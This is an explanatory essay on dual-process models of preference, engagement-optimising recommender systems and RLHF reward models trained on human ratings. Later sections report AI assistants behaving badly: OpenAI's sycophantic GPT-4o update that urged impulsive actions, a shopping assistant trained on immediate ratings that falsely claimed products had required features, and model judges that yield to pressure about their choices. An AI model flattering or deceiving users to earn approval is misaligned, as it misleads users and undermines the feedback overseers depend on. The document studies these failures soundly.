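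Extra noise pulls choices towards an even split, while a higher ψ can push them past it. In Shiv and Fedorikhin's experiment with real desserts, memorising the longer number raised cake's share above half, which noise alone would not normally do. An observer using load in this way should include choices in which System 1's favourite already has more than half the share, because noise would reduce that share and a higher ψ would increase it.

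### Response times

Sorting choices by how long they took can fail to separate those made by a fast System 1 from those made by a slow System 2, as Ian Krajbich and colleagues (2015) showed in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. People decide quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they value the options almost equally. If most people in an experiment clearly prefer keeping money, selfish choices will be fast, even if everyone uses the same process for every decision.

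Krajbich and colleagues reanalysed data from two choice experiments. Once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option to the other, neither type of choice was systematically faster. They could also reproduce, remove or reverse an earlier link between speed and selfishness by varying a well-known experiment. A dieter who quickly chooses a donut may therefore be acting on impulse or just finding the decision easy, and one who slowly chooses kale may be resisting temptation or have hardly any preference.

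The same connection between speed and strength can help an observer who does not assume two systems. *Time Will Tell*, by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021), studies people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. The option they choose more often may not have the higher average utility. Suppose x is better than y by 1 unit on 60 occasions out of 100, and y is better by 3 units on the other 40. The person chooses x more often, but y is better by 0.6 units on average.

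Response times can reveal this, because she would choose y quickly and x slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that x has the higher average utility if, for every time limit, she chooses x within the limit at least as often as y. They assume only that larger differences in utility lead to faster decisions. Her choices of x within a given limit are therefore those in which the utility of x exceeded that of y by at least a certain amount. If x exceeds y by each amount at least as often as y exceeds x by that amount, x must have the higher average utility. In the example, she chooses y more often within short limits and x more often within long ones, so the test is inconclusive, and an analyst who had relied on counting choices would have reason to doubt the result.

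Several recent methods for learning preferences use a more specific model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. Let v be the strength of her preference for x over y and a the threshold. In the simplest version,

v/a = (share choosing x − share choosing y) / average decision time

Suppose a is 1 for two people, and v is 3 for one and 5 for the other. In 50 choices, both would most likely pick x every time, so their choices alone would look the same. But their average decision times would be 0.33 and 0.20, which would reveal the difference in v.

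*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li and colleagues, 2024) combines choices and response times in this way and finds that the times add the most information when the preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Ayush Sawarni, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar and Vasilis Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a related result for reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. With choices alone, the error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and response times reduce this to polynomial growth. People also differ in speed for reasons unrelated to preference, such as distraction or slow reading, so *ResponseRank* (Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups of similar decisions.

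None of these methods separates impulse from reflection. If the quick choices of y in the earlier example were cravings, the average would give them extra weight, although a dual-process theorist might want to discount them. In Peysakhovich's model, decision time would reflect the size of Aδ₂ⁿ − Bδ₁ⁿ. The dieter would choose a donut quickly when she could eat it immediately, decide most slowly about a snack two periods away, and decide faster again at longer delays. Timing her choices at several delays could make the estimates of A and B more precise, but a single quick choice of a donut would be interpreted only as a strong preference for donuts.

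## Recommender systems and users who regret what they watch

Watching videos all evening, like quickly choosing a donut, can look like a strong preference even if the person regrets it. Platforms rely on measures of engagement, such as clicks, watch time or session length, because they can record them for every user. Few people answer a survey about whether the evening was worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

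### A viewer with two systems

In the model, a user watches a stream of items one after another. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while System 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 remains interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
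- p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1 and makes her want one more. They call this moreishness, as with crisps.

If an item appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to continue.

Her session therefore has two parts. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more to her than doing something else. After that she gains nothing from watching and loses W on every item, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to System 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two parts gives

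expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It foresees both parts of the session and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

The table compares two users for whom v is 2 and W is 1.

| | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95, p = 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
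| q = 0.9, p = 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Both users watch 20 items. The first enjoys all of them, while the second loses as much on her last ten as she gained on her first ten, so she would have been just as well off watching nothing.

A platform that looked at the full distribution of session lengths, not just the average, could tell these two apart. But swapping the values of p and q leaves that distribution unchanged. If v is 3, a user with a q of 0.95 and a p of 0.9 gets a utility of 31, and a user with those values swapped gets 1, yet the platform couldn't distinguish them with any amount of data on session lengths.

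### How engagement can rise while utility falls to zero

Suppose the platform can make its content more moreish without changing anything else. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, its experiments would produce these results.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column. Sessions get longer with every change until the user suddenly quits, because a visit has become worth less to her than staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves her with a utility of zero. As long as a visit still has positive utility for her, the platform can raise p a little and keep her longer. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who announce that they are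 deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

Utility does not fall below zero in the model only because System 2 correctly predicts how long the session will last. A user who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 expects a utility of 6 from each visit but gets −9, and she will keep coming back until she learns the true value. The model therefore probably understates the harm to people who underestimate how long they will stay.

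### When engagement is a good guide

If p is zero and the platform improves its content so that v and q rise together, longer sessions mean happier users. Often, though, the same quality makes an item both more enjoyable and harder to leave. If v is 2 + p and q is still 0.9, the user is best off when p is about 0.68, where she watches 12 items and gets a utility of 14.7. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.95, where she watches nearly 30 items and gets no utility. A platform that pursues engagement therefore helps her until p reaches about 0.68, and banning moreish content altogether would leave her with a utility of only 10.

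Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur without conflict between the two systems. Someone repairing a tap might find a short video with a value (v) of 3 and a span (q) of 0.5, which gives her a session of two items and a utility of 4. A drawn-out series with a v of 1.2 and a q of 0.9 would keep her for ten items but give her a utility of only 2.

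Maximising engagement serves users well when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, value (v) always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the user's best possible session would last ten items. By the paper's bound, maximising engagement then lowers her utility by at most about 1.2, from a best possible level of around 10.

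### How a platform could find out

A platform can't observe p directly, but it can ask people after a session how satisfied they are and compare their answers with session length. If q is larger than p, very long sessions mostly come from people who remained interested, so satisfaction eventually rises with length. If p is larger, they mostly come from people who could not stop, so satisfaction eventually falls. This comparison requires far fewer answers than ranking every video by survey. The platform can also count visitors. If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people open the app, it has probably made the content more moreish.

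Break reminders both test for the problem and reduce it. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a suggestion to take a break for the user with a q of 0.9 and a p of 10/11, who gets nothing from her 20 items. The break has no value, does not appeal to System 1 and does not change System 2's interest. On average, p falls to 0.82, v falls to 1.8 and q rises to 0.91. Her session shrinks to between 15 and 16 items, including breaks, and her utility rises from 0 to 4.4. If her p were zero, the same breaks would only annoy her, lowering her utility from 10 to 8.9. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the platform learns that System 1 had been keeping them there.

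The number of suggestions on the screen matters too. In an extended version of the model, the user looks over several thumbnails and immediately picks one that appeals to System 1, if there is one. If each has a 20 percent chance of appealing, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent with five thumbnails and 89 percent with ten. More suggestions also give System 2 a better selection, so the best number depends on the content. Maximising engagement usually means showing more suggestions than are good for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it means showing fewer.

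### Judging content by whether people come back

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) infer utility from the time between a user's sessions. They reason that users keep returning to a platform in the long run if they find it useful, while the urge to return after a tempting session soon fades.

They model a person's visits as a Hawkes process, in which every visit temporarily raises the chance of another. The rate of visits at any moment is a constant plus a contribution from each past session:

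a₁c₁e^(−c₁s) + a₂c₂e^(−c₂s)

Here s is the time since that session. The strengths a₁ and a₂ depend on how moreish and how useful the session was to this person, and c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that c₁ is larger, and in their simulations c₁ is mostly 4 and c₂ is 1. If a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, one session adds the following amounts to the visit rate:

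| Time since the session | From System 1 | From System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The System 1 and System 2 effects each lead directly to a quarter of an extra visit on average, but System 1's visits come almost at once. If celebrity gossip brings a person back within the hour and cooking videos bring her back the next day, the method gives the cooking videos a higher utility. The platform describes each item by known features, finds the System 1 and System 2 tastes that make her pattern of visits most likely, and ranks items by the System 2 tastes alone.

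Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method recovers both sets of tastes. The proof relies on the fact that two exponential curves that fall at different speeds have different shapes, which is also why delay helped to separate the dieter's two motives. It also requires that the person sees sufficiently varied content, and that what the platform shows her does not depend on when she visited before. Most real recommender systems would violate the last condition, because they adjust to each visit.

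The tests used simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by the estimated System 2 tastes achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of both sets of tastes, which stood in for engagement, achieved about half that utility once the two sets conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate the two sets of tastes.

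It also needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help if those people also have similar tastes.

The method's main weakness is its assumption about fading. Habits can bring people back for months, and the method would count those visits as evidence of utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and they expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to utility than engagement, though not for every user.

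### Separating enrichment from temptation

A service that lends or streams films usually has another source of evidence, because people rate what they have watched. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each person: enrichment, which is what she really wants from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Her choices and her ratings both mix the two, but in different proportions:

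choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The method assumes that f is larger than c. People usually think more about a film when they rate it than when they pick it, so enrichment should count for more in the rating.

Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, which are typical values in the simulations. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 gets a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. A cat video with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 gets a choice score of 6.5 and a rating score of 3.5. Someone who knew c and f could calculate each video's enrichment and temptation from its two scores.

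If c and f are unknown, one person's scores for one film are not enough to determine its enrichment and temptation. The documentary's scores would fit equally well if ratings reflected only enrichment (f = 1), with an enrichment of 6.5 and a temptation of 2.5. Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate all these values together from many people and films, using the patterns that the films and people share.

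Knowing which film is most enriching does not settle what to recommend. One of the authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The person may reject a worthy suggestion and do something worse instead. Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows the scores and how likely each alternative is, it should recommend whichever item gives the highest value of

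(chance she picks it) × (its enrichment) + (chance she doesn't) × (enrichment of what she would do instead)

The table shows this calculation for three videos and two evenings, using illustrative numbers. Her alternative is gambling online (enrichment 0) on one evening and studying for an exam (enrichment 9) on the other.

| | Enrichment | Chance she picks it | Result if she would gamble | Result if she would study |
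|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 60% | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Cat video | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The popular science show is the best suggestion for the gambler, and even the cat video would do her more good than the lecture, which she would ignore. The platform should suggest the lecture to the student because she will probably turn it down and go back to her books.

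In simulations with 1,000 people and 250 items, this rule produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. It still did so when the platform had to estimate the scores from past behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues also used MovieLens, a set of 32 million real film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated the offers and clicks. They also assumed that temptation plays no part in MovieLens ratings, fitted their model, treated the fitted values as the truth, and tested the recommender in the resulting simulation. The recommender did best there too, but this is weak evidence that real people would be better off, because the simulated users behaved as the model assumes people do.

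A platform would also have to know how enriching its users' alternatives are, and Anwar and colleagues propose using brief surveys to find out. People might answer them honestly, but a video service may be reluctant to ask its users whether they ought to be studying.

### Do people really watch more than they want?

In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman (2009) studied four months of records from an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. They scored films by how much people felt they should watch them, as with documentaries, or simply wanted to, as with action films. Customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films. They were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had received the "should" film first. This raised the chance of a reversal by about 1.3 percentage points from a baseline of 12 percent.

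This is evidence from real customers that plans and choices diverge in the direction the models predict, but the effect is small. Even a perfectly consistent viewer may leave a documentary on the shelf because it suits fewer evenings. The gap narrowed as customers gained experience with the service, which suggests that some learned to order films they would actually watch.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) measured the problem on phones in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They recorded the time people spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants received an app that let them set their own daily limits, starting the next day. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, though the app gave them no financial incentive to do so. Their willingness to limit themselves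 suggests that some of them knew they had a self-control problem.

The researchers also paid some people to use these apps less for three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day then, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, so using the apps seems to form a habit that lasts for weeks. A habit that lasts this long could be mistaken for utility in Agarwal and colleagues' data. Participants also somewhat underestimated their future use, like the user who expected a utility of 6 and got −9.

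Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of the time people spent on these apps. This estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the 22-minute figure.

People can also regret using a platform without any inner conflict. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted 59 dollars if other students stayed on it, but they would have paid 28 dollars for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A student with these answers opens the app because she dislikes being the only one missing out, not because she is giving in to System 1, so a recommender that served her System 2 perfectly would not solve her problem.

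### Recommending what people say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could instead rank content by what they say they want. Poruz Khambatta and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 6,500 people in *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off*. They randomly gave people recommendations based on either their actual preferences or the preferences they would like to have. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off and more often thought their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again.

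A dual-self model would predict the drop in clicks. The other results are self-reported, though, and someone who has just described her ideals may be reluctant to say that content chosen to match them wasted her time. A better test would be whether she still uses the service a month later, which a single session can't measure.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for people with the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. In early 2023, they asked about 800 users about both sets of tweets. Among the political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. The algorithm also selected more tweets hostile to the other political side, which left readers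 feeling worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

Temptation is one explanation for the gap between what people engage with and what they say they like. Another is that people often reply to tweets because they object to them, and such replies don't indicate liking. The second explanation only requires interpreting engagement more accurately, without assuming a dual-process model.

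When Milli and colleagues instead ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, users saw less anger and hostility but possibly more content that agreed with what they already believed, so people may not want to hear from their opponents even on reflection.

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets users describe what they want in ordinary language, since asking them to judge every item would take too long. A user might ask for films with a certain mood, or for no political content after 8 p.m. During training, a language model estimates how well many items would satisfy many such requests, and a smaller, faster model learns to imitate its estimates. The recommender then adds the smaller model's estimate to its usual engagement score, with a weight that sets how much the request counts.

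The researchers tried the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with both written requests and filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with only the filters. The order varied. The ratings below are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | With written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
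| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Share of films marked "interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Share of films already seen | 5% | 15% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in films marked "interested". Carroll and colleagues conclude that users gained control without engaging less. With 19 people, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in engagement. Users may also mark a film "interested" and never watch it, like the customers who left their documentaries unwatched. The improvement may have come simply from a better search tool, which would help a person with no inner conflict just as much. Testing whether written requests strengthen System 2 would require following people at home for weeks, on evenings when they are tired and something easier to watch is one click away.

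### Incentives or user models?

Many critics would say that platforms know they are harming users. Advertisers pay for attention whether or not the user regrets it, so a company has reason to keep p high even if it understands the damage. Kleinberg and colleagues set profit aside to show that a well-meaning platform could cause the same harm by mistake. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed solely for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it learned only from her clicks.

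Their argument shows that a bad model of users is enough to cause harm, but not that bad models cause the harm people actually suffer. In their model, a company that knew p, q and v exactly and earned money on every item would choose the same content as the well-meaning company that knew none of them. Either way, the user watches 20 items and gets a utility of zero, so an outsider can't infer the company's motives from how its users fare.

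Kleinberg and colleagues reply that even someone who blames the profit motive needs a model of the user, because a regulator who wants to restrict harmful practices has to identify them. Autoplay, for example, does much more damage on a feed of gossip than on a course of science lectures. This is a good reason to study users, though in giving it they concede that better models alone may change little at a company that profits from the harm.

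Profit can also favour restraint, since users who quit bring in no revenue. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes that a company cares about long-term engagement and that people's interest declines as they keep watching, which gives the company its own reason to suggest a pause. But the interests of company and user only partly overlap. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making sessions so tempting that people keep coming back on System 1 impulses.

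A company's response to learning that engagement is a misleading measure would be better evidence of its motives. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that sending people far fewer notifications reduced their use of the app at first, but that over about a year use recovered and then rose, while satisfaction improved. The company kept the change. The results of a short experiment had been misleading about the company's own interests as well as its users', so correcting the error required no sacrifice. A harder test would be whether the company kept a change that made users happier but permanently reduced the time they spent on the app.

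## Ratings and comparisons used to train language models

Recommender systems learn mostly from what people do, but developers of language models also ask people which answers they like. A rating seems closer to a considered opinion than a click does, because the person has stopped to judge. But she may have judged in a few seconds, and a flattering answer could appeal to her in the same way as a video that makes her want to watch more.

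### How comparisons become a reward model

In the usual procedure, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the one she prefers. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns each answer a score, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

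P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is softmax choice between two options with σ set to 1, so fitting a reward model to the annotators' choices by maximum likelihood is a simple form of IRL.

Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to B, and 88 of 100 prefer B to C. The formula then puts A about 1 unit above B and B about 2 units above C. A is therefore about 3 units above C, so the model predicts that 95 of 100 annotators would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared those two answers.

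That prediction assumes a single utility scale. If most annotators preferred C to A, as in a game of rock, paper, scissors, no set of scores could fit all three results. The formula also assumes that the scale is stable, so an answer's score doesn't depend on who judged it, how quickly, or in what mood. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that developers who treat judgments as interchangeable in this way need only one annotation per pair.

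### Noise, bias or a second set of preferences

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The table gives three explanations, with illustrative numbers, and the evidence each would need.

| Claim about the ratings | How it could produce 60% | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| They are noisy | The flattering answer is better by 0.4, and choices vary at random | The same people often change their choice when asked again, in no particular direction |
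| They are biased | The candid answer is better by 0.6, but praise makes an answer seem better by 1 | Adding praise alone shifts choices, and people accept that the shift is a mistake |
| They express different preferences | Two thirds of ratings are impulsive and favour flattery 80% of the time; the rest are reflective and favour it 20% of the time | The same people, with the same information and no mistake to correct, reliably favour flattery on impulse and candour on reflection |

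A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn the same difference of 0.4 in all three cases. More ratings would make up for noise, but if the score is biased, they would only estimate the biased score more precisely. In the third case they wouldn't help either, because the score would be a compromise between two rankings, like r₂ + ψr₁ in Peysakhovich's model.

An annotator may choose quickly just because the choice is easy, as the research on response times showed, so the speed of a rating doesn't establish whether it came from System 1 or System 2. Comparing two long answers also takes some working memory, since the annotator has to remember the first while she reads the second. Pressing a thumbs-up button after a single answer probably takes less, but neither kind of record shows how much thought the annotator gave it.

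Psychologists' two-response design could provide better evidence of whether annotators have two sets of preferences. Annotators would judge the same pair of answers twice, first under time pressure and then without it. A different judgment the second time would not be enough evidence, because the annotator might have noticed a factual error. The experimenters would need pairs in which both answers were accurate and annotators already knew everything relevant.

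### How much noise a reward model can absorb

Random errors shrink the differences between scores but don't change their order until half the labels are wrong. If 88 percent of annotators prefer B to C, the difference between their scores is 2. Switching 10 percent of the labels at random lowers the share who prefer B to about 80 percent and the difference to 1.4. Switching 30 percent lowers the share to 65 percent and the difference to 0.6.

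Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models, using about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. For a small reward model, the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers fell by half when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it fell by half at about 33 percent. The usual measure, how often the model ranks a new pair correctly, was much less sensitive. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the small model's accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point.

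Errors could do far more damage when they were not random. Wu switched the labels on 30 percent of the pairs, either those with the smallest differences in score or those with the largest. Errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while errors on the clear ones left it largely intact. This matters because an annotator's mood or a flattering phrase probably has the most influence on close pairs.

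### Choices that people do not recognise as swapped

Wu also tested whether annotators would notice if someone replaced the answer they had chosen. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness", after experiments from 2005 in which people rarely noticed that a photograph they were holding was not the one they had picked. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained ten of their choices. For four of the ten, the page presented the rejected answer as the one the worker had chosen.

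The workers objected in only 18 of 200 cases. One worker who did not object had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it for being specific and accurate. In 21 percent of all cases, the explanation drew on the substituted answer. In 34.5 percent it drew on the original choice, so some workers seem to have remembered their reasons but either missed the swap or did not mention it. Most of the other explanations were too vague to trace to either answer.

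The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make, which makes written reasons a doubtful check on a rating. It does not show that the original choices were mistaken or came from System 1, because the swap happened after each worker had chosen. An ordinary RLHF system would have recorded the original choice. These workers also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when coin tosses would give 50 percent, which is more worrying for the ratings themselves. Noise or differences in taste could explain this. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help to separate the two, but Wu did not do so.

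Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so Wu ran a similar test on 15 of them, calmly telling each model that it had chosen the answer it had actually rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in between 4 and 33 percent. Some models seem to have caught the error by comparing the claim with their earlier explanation. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, acceptance rose significantly in four models, in one case from 1.5 to 52 percent.

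Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the typical model changed its choice in 91 percent of cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer ones. But they give little reason to expect a model judge's ratings to be unaffected by how someone asks for them.

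Ratings can also vary systematically with annotators' beliefs about what the AI system can do, even when neither bias nor a second system is involved. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, and one who expects it to make mistakes should prefer the longer one, even if both annotators want the same things. In an experiment, the researchers significantly changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities.

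### Decision rules and stated reasons

A reward model can be wrong about how people combine facts to make a decision. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) examines how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people care whether a patient has dependents but not how many. A model that gives each dependent the same weight can't represent this rule.

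Cousins and colleagues' model of how a person chooses between two patients has two stages. The first learns how the person transforms each fact about a patient, for example by ignoring it or counting only whether it exceeds a threshold. The second adds up the results and compares the patients, in one version with the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers prove that any choices satisfying a few conditions must have this form. One condition is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.

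They fitted the model separately to each participant in two earlier studies, one with 15 people and the other with 40. On choices held back for testing, its average accuracy was 90 percent in both studies, compared with 90 and 89 percent for logistic regression, which gives every fact a fixed weight. The new model hardly improved prediction, but it made the rules easier to see. For one participant, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents.

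Such a rule could come from either system. The person may ignore the second and third child to save effort, or she may believe on reflection that a patient with any dependents should have priority. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the threshold could be part of her planner or her reward function, and her choices would be the same. A developer who copied the rule could be preserving a considered moral view or a shortcut that the person would rather drop.

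People asked to explain their preferences may not know their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people who dealt with email at work make 750 comparisons, each time choosing which of two emails they would rather have an AI assistant help them answer. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the matter was routine.

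Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important of the four factors. But across the 16 types of email, urgency had practically no correlation with their choices, while effort had a correlation of 0.60. Lai and colleagues then predicted the choices in three simple ways.

| Weights given to the four factors | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Participants' own rankings | 57.7% |
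| Equal weights | 58.9% |
| Weights based on behaviour | 61.3% |

The researchers describe this as a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong. On average, participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency (2.18 against 2.06, where 1 is the top rank), and the methods differed in accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. The results show that people greatly overestimated how much urgency affected them. They don't show that participants chose on impulse against their considered judgment, since participants explained each choice when they made it. About a fifth of those explanations also mentioned urgency.

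### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic (too eager to please and agree with users). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

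The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

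Immediate approval clearly diverged from considered judgment here, but the approval and the doubts came from different people. The expert testers also knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, and may have been applying those rather than predicting what users would want on reflection. OpenAI gave no figures on how many users who liked the update later changed their minds.

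Even if they did, the explanation might not involve two systems. A user might enjoy praise in one answer and be tired of it by the twentieth. Or she might discover that the model praises every business plan, and conclude that its praise for hers was worthless. In that case, she has learned something, and her preferences may not have changed. To show a conflict between System 1 and System 2, OpenAI would need evidence that users knew the praise was empty, wanted a candid assistant, and pressed thumbs-up anyway.

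### Ratings after the outcome is known

Delayed ratings let people judge advice by its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome. A language model gave the ratings during training, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

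Each participant had to shop for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then found out whether it had the required feature, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
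|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. Training on immediate ratings had rewarded false claims that a product had the required feature. Unlike OpenAI's account, this experiment recorded an earlier and a later judgment from the same people.

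However, the second rating fell because buyers, who had wanted an 8K television all along, learned a fact that the assistant had misrepresented. The result is therefore evidence that immediate ratings can reward deception, not that people have two sets of preferences. Delayed ratings might also help with temptation, but testing that would require an assistant that told people the truth and still left them with regrets.

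### Giving less weight to doubtful ratings

Developers could instead keep the immediate ratings and reduce the influence of those that seem unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a weight λ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(r(A) − r(B))))

(The paper's symbol for this weight is β, but it has nothing to do with present bias.) A low λ means that the annotator's choice reveals little about which answer is better. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each comparison:

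λ = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the value of D at which λ falls to one half, and k controls how sharply λ falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a weight λ of 0.98, while one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. Because D depends on the answer the annotator chose, an annotator who answers a misleading question without being misled keeps her full influence.

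Many of the test questions resemble Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken and studied philosophy, and most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

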